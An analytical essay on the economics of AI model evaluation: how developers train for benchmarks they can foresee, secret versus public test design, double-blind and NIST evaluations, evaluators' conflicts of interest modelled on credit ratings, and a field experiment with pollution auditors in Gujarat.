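If the evaluator announces that it will test English and French, the developer puts half a unit into each. The model scores √0.5, or about 0.71, in both and zero in the other two, so its average over all four languages is 0.35. If the evaluator will instead test one language, with each equally likely, the developer puts a quarter of a unit into each. The model then scores √0.25, or 0.50, in every language, so its average is also 0.50. The second model is better for society even though its published score is lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.71.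 A customer who compared the published scores without knowing how the tasks were chosen would buy the worse model.

Truong and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. If a fixed, published set of tasks leaves out part of F, and the scoring rule doesn't rate all models equally, then the developer builds the wrong model for some possible combination of missing tasks and social weights. To prove this, they pick a model that scores below the top on the published tasks, and suppose there is a missing task on which it does so well that society would prefer it overall. The developer still builds a different model, because only the published tasks affect its payoff.

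So a fixed test may achieve good coverage but can't guarantee it. If training a model to refuse in English also made it refuse in Swahili, the developer in the example would do much less damage by ignoring Swahili. The theorem is about the worst case, and how close real models come to it depends on how well skills carry over between tasks.

### Why a random draw broadens effort

When the evaluator draws a single task at random, the developer has to guess which one. Call its belief π: π(f) is the probability it gives to task f. The developer's best choice is the model with the highest average performance weighted by π. If π happens to equal μ, this is also the best model for society. If it doesn't, Truong and colleagues bound the damage:

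loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

The loss is the best achievable average performance minus the average performance of the developer's model. B is the largest possible difference in score between any two models on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no task in common.

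The evaluator doesn't need to have a test for every task. In the example, it might have only English and French questions, and the developer would still train for Hindi and Swahili if it thought they could come up. Saying less about the evaluator's tasks gets the developer to use what it knows. This is why the result requires secrecy as well as a lottery. A lottery between two known languages would leave the average at 0.35.

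The result also depends on what the developer believes. Suppose it thinks that English and French each have a 40 per cent chance of coming up and the other two languages 10 per cent each. It will then spend 94 per cent of its effort on English and French, and the average over the four languages will be 0.43. The total variation distance is 0.3 and B is 1, so the theorem's upper limit on the loss is 1.2. The actual loss is 0.07, and no loss could exceed 1. The bound is therefore loose, but it shows what the loss depends on. If the developer has never thought about Swahili, it splits its effort among the other three languages. The average is again 0.43, but the model never refuses a dangerous request in Swahili. A lottery also cannot make a developer prepare for a task that neither side has thought of.

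### How repeated tests leak

A score based on one random task is very noisy. Suppose a model's scores on a pool of 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. A one-task score then also has a standard deviation of 30 points, while the average score on 25 tasks drawn from the pool has a standard deviation of about 5. Evaluators therefore want to use many tasks, and most leaderboards run repeatedly. Both practices reveal what the evaluator tends to test.

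In the four-language example, if the evaluator has only English and French questions, the developer can learn this over repeated rounds, each of which reveals one language. It starts by believing that all four languages are equally likely, as firmly as if it had already seen each one once. After four rounds, two in English and two in French, the developer has shifted enough effort for the average to fall from 0.50 to 0.45. After twelve rounds it is 0.40, and it keeps falling towards 0.35, the result for the published test.

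Truong and colleagues bound this decline too. If the developer has seen m tasks in total, counting repeats, and F contains |F| tasks, the loss is at most

4Bm / (m + |F|).

With 1,000 tasks, 10 of them shown per round and 10 rounds, m is 100 and the bound is about 0.36B. No loss can be greater than B, so the bound says nothing once m reaches a third of |F|. (The proof is more generous than it has to be. A tighter step would replace the 4 with a 2, and the bound would then be 0.18B here and stay informative until m equalled |F|.)

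The bound assumes a developer who is slow to change its starting belief. The proof gives that belief the weight of |F| observations, so in this case it takes 1,000 observed tasks to count for as much as the initial guess. The theorem as stated, however, describes a starting belief with the weight of a single observation, which would make the denominator m + 1 and the bound useless as soon as the developer had seen one task. Real developers probably also learn faster than the model allows because they generalise. Someone who has seen 100 tasks that all involve breaking into web servers will soon guess what the next one involves, but the developer in the model treats every task as unrelated to the others.

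Leakage does harm here only if the test over-represents some tasks relative to their social importance. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to that importance, a developer that learned the pattern perfectly would train for exactly what society wants. The evaluator therefore has to correct the test's coverage. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind protects against memorisation, but still lets the developer specialise in the tasks the test over-represents.

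Truong and colleagues propose a correction that the evaluator repeats in rounds. In each round, the evaluator looks for a task that has too little weight in the test for its importance, and moves a fraction ρ of the test's total weight to that task and similar ones. Over t rounds, the part of the bound that comes from the original bias is multiplied by (1 − ρ)<sup>t</sup>. At ρ = 0.1, 12 per cent of it remains after 20 rounds. Some error persists because the evaluator fills gaps imprecisely.

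Faster correction lets the evaluator show more tasks. If σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, the paper's rule of thumb for the best number per round is

k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With 1,000 tasks and σ = 0.3, this gives about 3 tasks at ρ = 0.1 and about 6 at ρ = 0.4. The rule arbitrarily counts noise and misdirected effort as equally bad, so the increase is more reliable than the exact numbers.

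Evaluators can find gaps in a test by reading incident reports, reviewing which languages or skills it covers, and checking whether rankings change when they use different tasks. These methods should catch a chatbot that gives poor advice in Hindi, because users will complain. They're less promising for dangerous skills, where the first sign of a gap may be an attack. In practice, evaluators are also slow to fill gaps. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

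Truong and colleagues simulated how these forces combine, using data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. From the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills that could account for those results. The simulation used 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only four of the skills, and so only the 90 tasks that required no others, while the developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight. In a single round with a random draw, a developer that knew about every skill and could measure enough tasks came close to the best possible average. When the evaluator instead published its tasks, the developer's effort stayed tilted towards the four skills the evaluator knew, however many tasks it released.

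Truong and colleagues then ran 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With correction at ρ = 0.1 or 0.2, it rose, peaked and then fell. The worst results came from showing many tasks and correcting slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. Only the tasks come from real data. The developer is simulated and follows the theory's assumptions, so the experiment is no evidence that OpenAI or Google would train more broadly if tests became secret.

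### Secrecy and the dishonest evaluator

Truong and colleagues' argument for secrecy depends on their assumption that the evaluator is "benevolent". Suppose a developer has neglected Hindi and Swahili, so that its model's true average is 0.35. An evaluator that wants the developer's business could draw all four languages, drop the two zeros and report 0.71 as the average of a random selection. It could also tell a favoured client which languages to prepare. The same secrecy that is meant to stop developers from predicting the test makes both tricks hard to detect. As in the persuasion example when the test was hidden, wary readers ignore the score and trusting readers are misled. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce auditability and public accountability, but their game includes no readers who could be harmed by this.

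Some of this conflict would disappear if the evaluator could commit to its pool of tasks before testing, by depositing it with someone else and letting that person draw from it. Readers would then know that the evaluator hadn't picked tasks after seeing the model's answers, though they still couldn't tell whether the pool was lopsided from the start.

Another remedy, called tune-before-test, needs no secrecy. The evaluator gives every model the same training for the benchmark before scoring it, so a developer gains little from having trained for it already. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this procedure in a theoretical model with a benchmark designer and several developers who compete by training for the benchmark. Under tune-before-test, the competition settles on a single outcome that ranks the developers' models by their underlying quality. However, the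 evaluator has to be able to train the models, and developers of closed models may refuse. Tune-before-test also gives developers no reason to work on skills outside the benchmark, which was the problem with Hindi and Swahili.

### Public design with private content

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong et al. propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, as a compromise between full secrecy and full openness. The published design would include evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions from procedures.

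*Public AI Benchmarks* summarises a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer of a comparable arrangement, in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting an employee's results. The employee doesn't know which will be chosen, and so works on everything. This can be better than any fully open scheme if the employee knows more than the employer about which work comes easily, and dislikes risk. The first condition fits AI developers well. The second is less certain, since a company that needs one spectacular score to attract investors might prefer to gamble.

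The compromise is also compatible with the evaluation game, where the evaluator publishes its rules and hides only the tasks. But the average depends on how narrow the published design is. It is 0.50 if the evaluator announces that it will draw two of the four languages at random, and 0.35 if it announces English and French and keeps the questions secret. The design is public and the content private in both cases.

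*Public AI Benchmarks* compares five existing tests. Two are the SAT, a US college admissions exam run by the College Board, and the face recognition test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other three compare AI models: SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI; Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena; and HELM.

| Test | Can developers or candidates see the tasks beforehand? | What can readers see? | Remaining weakness |
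|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | No | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security suits human candidates, who remember little of the paper |
| NIST face recognition | No, and NIST often keeps the data secret afterwards | Protocols, error rates and detailed reports | Readers see little about specific tasks |
| SEAL | No | Broad categories and a description of the method | Outsiders can't reproduce the scores, and Scale AI also sells training data |
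| Chatbot Arena | No, because users keep writing new prompts | Prompts, answers, votes and the ranking formula | Developers can aim at the known formula |
| HELM | Yes, almost all of them | Nearly everything, including 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measurement | Developers can train on the questions |

HELM illustrates the risk of openness, and memorisation can have a large effect. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The SAT avoids this by guarding its questions. AI evaluators can't simply copy it, because testing a model through the developer's servers gives the developer every question in full, while a student half-remembers a few. *Public AI Benchmarks* therefore recommends that evaluators keep replacing hidden questions and limit how often they use each one.

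The case for public design is weaker. The comparison rates how much people trust each organisation, but doesn't measure whether its scores are biased. NIST and HELM get the highest ratings among the AI tests, and they also have the least to gain from any company's success. SEAL has the most obvious commercial interest and gets the lowest rating. Readers may be responding to who runs a test as much as to what they can see of it, and five cases can't separate the two explanations.

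*Public AI Benchmarks* is also unclear about whether scoring should be private. It counts the rule for marking answers and the formula for combining them as content to be kept private, but elsewhere lists scoring methods among the things evaluators should disclose. Truong and colleagues mention that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. *Public AI Benchmarks* concludes from the Chatbot Arena example that "content privatization must include" reporting protocols. Hiding the reporting rules from developers might make them harder to exploit, but readers need those rules to find out whether a score is the only one or the best of 27. Where the evaluator may favour the developer, scoring and reporting are among the first things it could skew, so readers have most to gain from seeing how both are done.

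### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that hosts its own model can normally see the questions. Until recently, evaluators had to rely on contracts and promises not to log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google tried in August 2026 with a Gemini Flash Lite model and partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment. By Google's account, cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't read the evaluator's questions and that the evaluator can't copy the model. The environment is a Google Cloud product, so an evaluator still depends on the developer's technology, but no longer only on its promises. The method can stop a developer from collecting questions, but it doesn't prevent an evaluator from choosing easy ones.

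NIST takes a different approach and runs the tests itself. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Some participants submit models. Others supply an unpublished dataset and a task to go with it, and learn in return how leading models perform on their data. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, each with a published plan:

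- In the quantum dot test, a model looks at an image of electrical measurements and judges whether it shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none. There are 641 trials.
- In the genome test, a model looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether a list of variants there is correct. There are 10,000 trials.
- In the public safety test, a model looks at three video frames and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

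NIST says it will post results for every system submitted and name the organisation that submitted it. This would address a weakness that secret questions don't, because a developer that entered 27 versions would have all 27 results published. The developer could still choose not to enter. NIST plans hundreds of tests eventually in its road map (2026), but the programme started with results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists it as "Example Model 1", with an average error rate of 56 per cent on the genome test, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

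NIST hides the questions but publishes the tasks, like the evaluator in the language example that announces it will test English and French. A developer can't memorise the genome images, but it can train its model to read such images and neglect related skills that NIST doesn't test. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. Although NIST has no stake in the results, anyone who accepts the rules can offer a dataset, so readers should also ask who supplied the data and what they stand to gain.

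### A simulation of private tests

Even an honest evaluator can make a score less useful by hiding part of a test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and the media. The simulation ran for 40 monthly rounds and ended with 13 benchmarks. Six numbers represented a model's abilities in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark and each group of consumers weighted these abilities differently. Language models made the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator in one set of 10 runs, and fixed rules made them in another set of 50.

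The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched the benchmark. In the runs with language models, making the benchmarks fully private instead of fully public narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine. The widening on those three wasn't chance, because it happened in every run with language models and in at least 96 per cent of the runs with fixed rules.

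It came from the way the simulation represented a private test. The hidden questions weighted the six abilities somewhat differently from the public version, as might happen if a hidden medical exam needed more logic and less factual recall. The clinical benchmark was meant mainly to measure knowledge, but most benchmarks in the simulation rewarded reasoning more, so developers had built models that were stronger in reasoning than in knowledge. For example, a model with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge scores about 0.61 if knowledge counts for 65 per cent of the score and reasoning for 35. If the hidden questions weight the two equally, it scores 0.65, even though neither the model nor its users' satisfaction has improved.

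When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and hid only the results for a time, the consistent pattern disappeared. The pattern also depended on which other benchmarks were in the market. In the runs with fixed rules where the opening benchmarks included a test of professional expertise, the gap never widened for clinical or legal reasoning but always widened for instruction following. When the researchers counted only consumers who cared a lot about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks.

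These results provide little evidence for or against the evaluation game's prediction that secrecy makes developers train more broadly. In the runs with fixed rules, 93 to 96 per cent of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and Dave and colleagues found no detectable effect on the abilities themselves on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. They also chose the weights by hand and didn't test whether the private half of any real benchmark differs from its public half in this way. An evaluator could check by running the same models on both halves, and could publish the comparison without revealing any hidden questions. In a separate, smaller set of runs, Dave and colleagues gave the evaluator a financial interest in the companies it tests.

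## Models of evaluators who are paid by developers

In the persuasion examples, the number w stood for how much an evaluator wanted the reader to approve a model, whatever the reason. Economists who study bond ratings have asked what happens when the reason is a fee. A credit rating agency estimates how likely a bond is to default, meaning that the borrower fails to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, who sell the bonds, probably because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An issuer that pays for a rating of its own bond is in much the same position as a developer that pays for a test of its own model.

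### Shopping for the best report

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, as Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, an issuer asks one or two agencies for a private "shadow rating" and then decides what to publish. Each rating is unbiased but contains random error, so if the issuer publishes only the higher of two, the published rating is too high on average.

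In this example, an AI model would score 60 out of 100 on a perfectly accurate programming test. Honest evaluators use different tasks, so their results scatter around 60. The developer orders several evaluations and publishes the highest score. The table gives the average published score for three amounts of scatter (standard deviation), assuming normally distributed errors.

| Evaluations ordered | Scatter of 1 point | Scatter of 5 points | Scatter of 10 points |
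|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 75.4 |

If scores scatter by 5 points, a developer that picks the best of five results will usually beat a rival that ordered one evaluation of a model whose true score is 63. In a test for dangerous skills, the developer would publish the lowest result instead. Seeing the test designs wouldn't tell readers how many other reports the developer had withheld, just as it wouldn't reveal hidden repeat runs, and the evaluators might not know the number either.

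Shopping for ratings is more useful when evaluators disagree more. Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if its ratings are noisy, and they argue that ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because issuers had moved from simple bonds to complicated bundles of mortgages. An issuer may even make its product more complex to get a wider range of ratings to choose from. The effect reverses at the extreme, because nobody pays for a rating so noisy that investors ignore it. In AI, shopping is probably least useful for established multiple-choice tests, on which evaluators should get similar results, and most useful for new tests of long or dangerous tasks. A developer that intends to shop would also benefit from choosing evaluators with small, noisy tests.

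More competition makes the problem worse or leaves it unchanged, since a larger number of agencies gives the issuer more ratings to choose from.

All this depends on readers taking the published rating at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp defend that assumption by pointing out that investors had learned to trust ratings on simple bonds and needed time to notice that complex bonds were different. If investors fully understood how issuers choose what to disclose, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would end up publishing every rating. Readers who know that some developers shop for evaluations, but can't tell which ones do, can correct for it only on average. Suppose that half of all developers order one evaluation and the other half publish the best of five, and that repeated evaluations of the same model have a standard deviation of 5 points. A reader who knows this might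 subtract the average inflation, 2.9 points, from every score. That would underrate the first group by 2.9 points and still overrate the second by the same amount.

A rule that issuers must publish every rating would in theory end ratings shopping, but an issuer can change the product slightly and say that the old rating was for something else. An AI developer could likewise train its model for another week and say that the old evaluation was of a different model.

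The other solution is to have readers pay, since they have little reason to want a flattering result. But a market like that can collapse. For example, an evaluation might cost £1 million and be worth £20,000 to each of 100 customers. If they all bought it, each would pay £10,000 and be better off. But if nobody else is buying, the first customer would have to pay the full £1 million and so declines, as does everyone after them. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that when this happens, biased ratings may be better than none.

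### Reputation against the fee

Rating agencies have long argued that they would lose their reputation if they gave dishonest ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when this threat is enough to keep them honest. In the model, an agency sets its fee, examines a bond and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. An agency that finds a problem must therefore choose between reporting it without being paid and falsely rating the bond "good" to collect the fee.

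Investors punish the agency only if the bond defaults and they discover that it lied. The agency inflates the rating if

fee > e × p × ρ,

where e is the probability that its bad finding is correct, p is the probability that a bad bond defaults, and ρ is the value of the future business it would lose. Suppose that an AI evaluator has found a model unsafe, that such findings are right 90 per cent of the time, and that an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of causing an incident that exposes the evaluator. If its reputation is worth £1 million, the expected cost of lying is 0.9 × 0.2 × £1 million, or £180,000. It will lie for any fee above that.

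Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who recognize an inflated rating, and trusting ones, who don't. Only trusting investors will overpay for a bad bond, so the more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay a rating agency for a false "good" rating. The same mechanism would make an AI evaluator more likely to inflate results for the general public than for a few expert buyers.

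If the issuer has to pay in advance, whatever the rating, the agency in this model no longer gains by lying. But the issuer can still shop around for a rating, and an agency that has already collected its fee has less reason to do careful work. OpenAI describes this kind of arrangement when it says that its payments to assessors don't depend on results. Even so, a fixed fee can reward leniency if the client may come back. Suppose a lenient report raises an evaluator's chance of getting the next £500,000 contract from 50 to 90 per cent. Leniency is then worth £200,000, more than the £180,000 it costs. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for large or repeat clients. Needing access to the next unreleased model can have the same effect.

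So far ρ has been a fixed number. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines where it comes from, and finds that reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Suppose an evaluator tests one advanced AI model a year, half of these models deserve to pass, and it earns £400,000 for each pass. If it is honest, it makes an average of £200,000 a year. If exposure would cost it five years of that income, its reputation is worth £1 million, and its expected loss from lying is £180,000, well below the £400,000 it gains. Higher fees don't help, because doubling the fee doubles both the gain and the expected loss. But if the evaluator also earned at least £245,000 a year from unrelated work, and would lose that too if exposed, honesty would pay. That is about 55 per cent of an honest evaluator's total income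 in this example.

A good record is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. According to Bolton and colleagues, a model by Mathis and co-authors can produce cycles in which a rating agency reports accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to sell inflated ratings.

Reputation is least likely to keep evaluators honest when their mistakes rarely come to light. If only 2 per cent of unsafe models led to an incident that exposed the evaluator, the expected cost of lying in the first example would fall from £180,000 to £18,000. Bolton and colleagues assume that, after a default, investors can tell a lie from an honest error, and they admit that this is somewhat extreme. The assumption is even more doubtful for AI, because an attacker may never reveal which model helped, and a lenient judgement about a borderline test result looks just like a reasonable one.

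The strength of the threat also changes over time. Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad bonds default. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) also relates the value of reputation to fee income and the job market for analysts. AI evaluators have reason to worry about both, because their clients are growing fast and also hire testers.

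Competition has mixed effects on honesty. A second good rating adds less to a bond's price than the first, so competing agencies can charge less and gain less from each lie. But an agency that shares the market has less future business to lose, and issuers can shop for the best rating. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve investors and issuers worse than one under a wide range of conditions. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, likewise find that competing agencies inflate ratings more than a monopolist does.

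Some economists think reputation works better than this. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. They still find a distortion, because buyers of ratings don't have to disclose them. Much of the disagreement is about how readers respond to ratings. Good ratings are worthless to issuers if readers ignore agencies whose good ratings mean nothing, but an agency can sell leniency for years if many readers are trusting or regulation requires them to rely on ratings.

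### Paying auditors to look harder

An evaluator can also fail by not testing thoroughly enough. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government could pay private auditors to invest in good tests of AI companies when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 companies, and every company must use an auditor. A high-quality auditor loses 1 unit of profit by investing in staff and tools, and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. A low-quality auditor breaks even and catches none.

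The companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how to behave. They have three strategies: always develop AI safely, never do so, or do so only under a high-quality auditor. The companies are racing for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under the published payoff formulas, if the auditor is weak, the company expects to earn about 24 by being safe and 35 by being unsafe. If the auditor is strong, it expects 44 by being safe and 31 by being unsafe. A strong auditor therefore changes what companies do, and the third strategy is the profitable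 one.

The government can pay every auditor a flat amount, pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught, or pay every auditor and take the money back from those who let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call the third option a vigilant incentive. The table gives each auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Flat payment: high / low quality | Bounty: high / low quality | Vigilant incentive: high / low quality |
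|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Flat payments fail because an auditor can collect them without spending anything on quality. Bounties also fail, even though only a competent auditor can earn one. Companies behave safely when they expect a competent auditor, so the auditor finds no violations and earns no bounty, however large. It then stops investing in quality, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a high-quality auditor earns a reward even when it finds nothing, because its presence has kept the company safe, while a low-quality auditor loses its payment. This works if the payment exceeds the cost of quality, which is 1 unit in this model.

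Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy more successful peers. Under bounties, auditors ended up not investing at all. Under the vigilant incentive, many but not all auditors invested in the situations where society wanted more safety than companies would choose. One reason some did not is that an auditor can save money by becoming careless once companies are safe whatever happens (first row of the table).

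This scheme requires the government to discover unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. If it can't, the vigilant incentive turns into a flat payment. The benefits were also weaker when the simulated market had about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which matters because few companies train the most advanced models. Overpaying also keeps strict auditors in business where the risks are low and they only slow companies down.

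More importantly for evaluators with ties to developers, the auditors in this model never slant a report to please a client. Companies can't choose a lenient auditor or refuse to rehire a strict one. The results therefore show how to pay honest auditors for effort. An auditor might still stay silent if it could earn more from a grateful company than the government would take back.

### Buying influence over the test

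Developers can also spend money on the test itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* treats a benchmark as a set of items with weights, and lets a company spend effort to change them. The new weight on item j is

ω<sub>j</sub> = ω<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup> + λℓa<sub>j</sub>,

where ω<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup> is the original weight, ℓ is the company's effort, a<sub>j</sub> records whether the item favours its model, and λ is how easily outsiders can influence the design. The paper's Proposition 5 holds that companies have more reason to seek influence when more depends on the score and when λ is higher.

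Suppose a model scores 80 on coding and 40 on reasoning, and a benchmark weights the two equally, giving the model an overall score of 60. If the developer persuades the evaluator to move a tenth of the total weight from reasoning to coding, the score rises to 64, although the model is no better. Suppose also that the cost of influence rises with the square of the effort. Doubling the reward for each extra point then doubles both the effort and the inflation of the score. Doubling λ, which is how far each unit of effort moves the weights, also doubles the effort but quadruples the inflation, because each unit of that effort has twice the effect. In this example, making the benchmark harder to influence therefore reduces inflation more than lowering the reward by the same factor.

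The proposition is close to common sense, and its short proof assumes that more weight on favourable items raises the company's score. The paper's data come from a firm that supplies expert evaluators and cover what experts earn, so they provide no estimate of λ or of how much influence companies have sought. The paper's most useful observation is that a company rarely needs to change any weights, because leaving an item out gives it a weight of zero. Whoever chooses which skills to test, or when to retire an unflattering task, can produce the same bias before any score is calculated.

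*The Benchmark Ceiling* also suggests why independent tests may be underfunded. Many people benefit from a valid benchmark, but its producer can charge for only part of that benefit and so invests too little. A developer that gains from a particular result has a stronger reason to pay.

### A simulated leaderboard company

In a separate experiment, Dave and colleagues turned the evaluator in their simulated AI market into a company with revenue of its own. They made four changes at once:

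- Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model each month, up to 10 in the runs with language models, and the leaderboard kept the best result.
- Paying developers got early information about new benchmarks, which moved their beliefs about the scoring 70 per cent of the way to the true weights.
- Four of the six developers received extra money for submissions. Two backed by a large technology company received by far the most.
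- The evaluator collected the submission fees and could also receive money from investors.

The researchers compared runs with and without these changes, and again measured the gap between published scores and consumers' satisfaction. In the two pairs of runs with language models, the gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the average increase was about one point out of 100.

Two pairs of runs establish very little. If the changes had no effect and each gap were equally likely to widen or narrow, both would widen a quarter of the time. The two runs in each pair had the same random events, but the researchers couldn't control the randomness in the language models' answers.

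The effect on competition is even less certain. When language models made the decisions, an index of market concentration fell slightly in both pairs, by 0.029 on average. In 30 runs with fixed rules, the index rose by 0.041, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Dave and colleagues treat neither result as established. In the runs with language models, one developer gained eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. They attribute this to its ability to use the extra submissions.

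The simulation's rules grant the extra submissions and early access, and the evaluator never decides whether to be lenient in return for money. The simulation can therefore explore what these privileges do, but not whether revenue would lead an evaluator to grant them. It also leaves out the evaluator's reputation, rival evaluators and disclosure of conflicts of interest, so it can't be used to weigh reputation against fees. All four changes were made together, so it is impossible to tell which one widened the gap. Some design choices, such as publishing scores without the usual three-month delay, made a large effect more likely. Another made it less likely, because published scores can never fall even in the ordinary version, so the scores used for comparison already favour good luck.

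### Common ground and missing numbers

The rating models differ on how well reputation works, but in several of them the client's power to withhold a report is a source of distortion. Developers keep that power even if they have to pay in advance. Having readers pay instead removes it, but there may then be too few buyers to fund the evaluation. Reputation and the vigilant incentive both depend on someone later discovering that an unsafe model got through, and an evaluator of dangerous skills could be wrong for years without an incident that revealed it.

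Researchers can't use any of these models to estimate how large the bias is for AI evaluators, because nobody has measured the quantities it depends on. One is how much honest evaluators' results differ when they test the same AI model. Several evaluators could estimate this by testing one AI model independently and publishing every result. Another is the number of reports that developers commission and never release, which outsiders know only for a few leaderboard cases. Nobody has good figures for how often a false reassurance is discovered, how much income an evaluator would lose if it were, or how many readers discount a result that the developer paid for. The effects of who pays are better documented in bond rating and auditing, where researchers have compared the same raters and auditors under different arrangements.

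## Evidence from pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials

In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate. The test design was also known in advance, since the rules fixed the format of the report and the limit for each pollutant. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently did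 not take all the measurements.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 factories that needed a private audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random choice, 240 factories stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one, which had four parts:

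- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

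Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. The table shows how many readings for dust in chimney gases fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Repeat readings just inside the limit |
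|---|---|---|
| Old: factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New: random assignment, central payment, checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the dust limit, while repeat readings showed that 59 per cent of them exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of repeat readings were within the limit, and auditors falsely passed another 29 per cent. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. It didn't eliminate them, as the remaining cluster of dust readings just inside the limit suggests.

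In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, and a firm's good record under one arrangement is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

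Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, but two findings suggest that the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings helped. Reported pollution in the new system had been drifting down, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. At factories in the old system, auditors were more accurate if they had recently had a reading repeated, presumably because they realised that a check could happen there too. A recent check made no such difference at factories in the new system, where auditors already expected checks. There is no similar evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or central payment.

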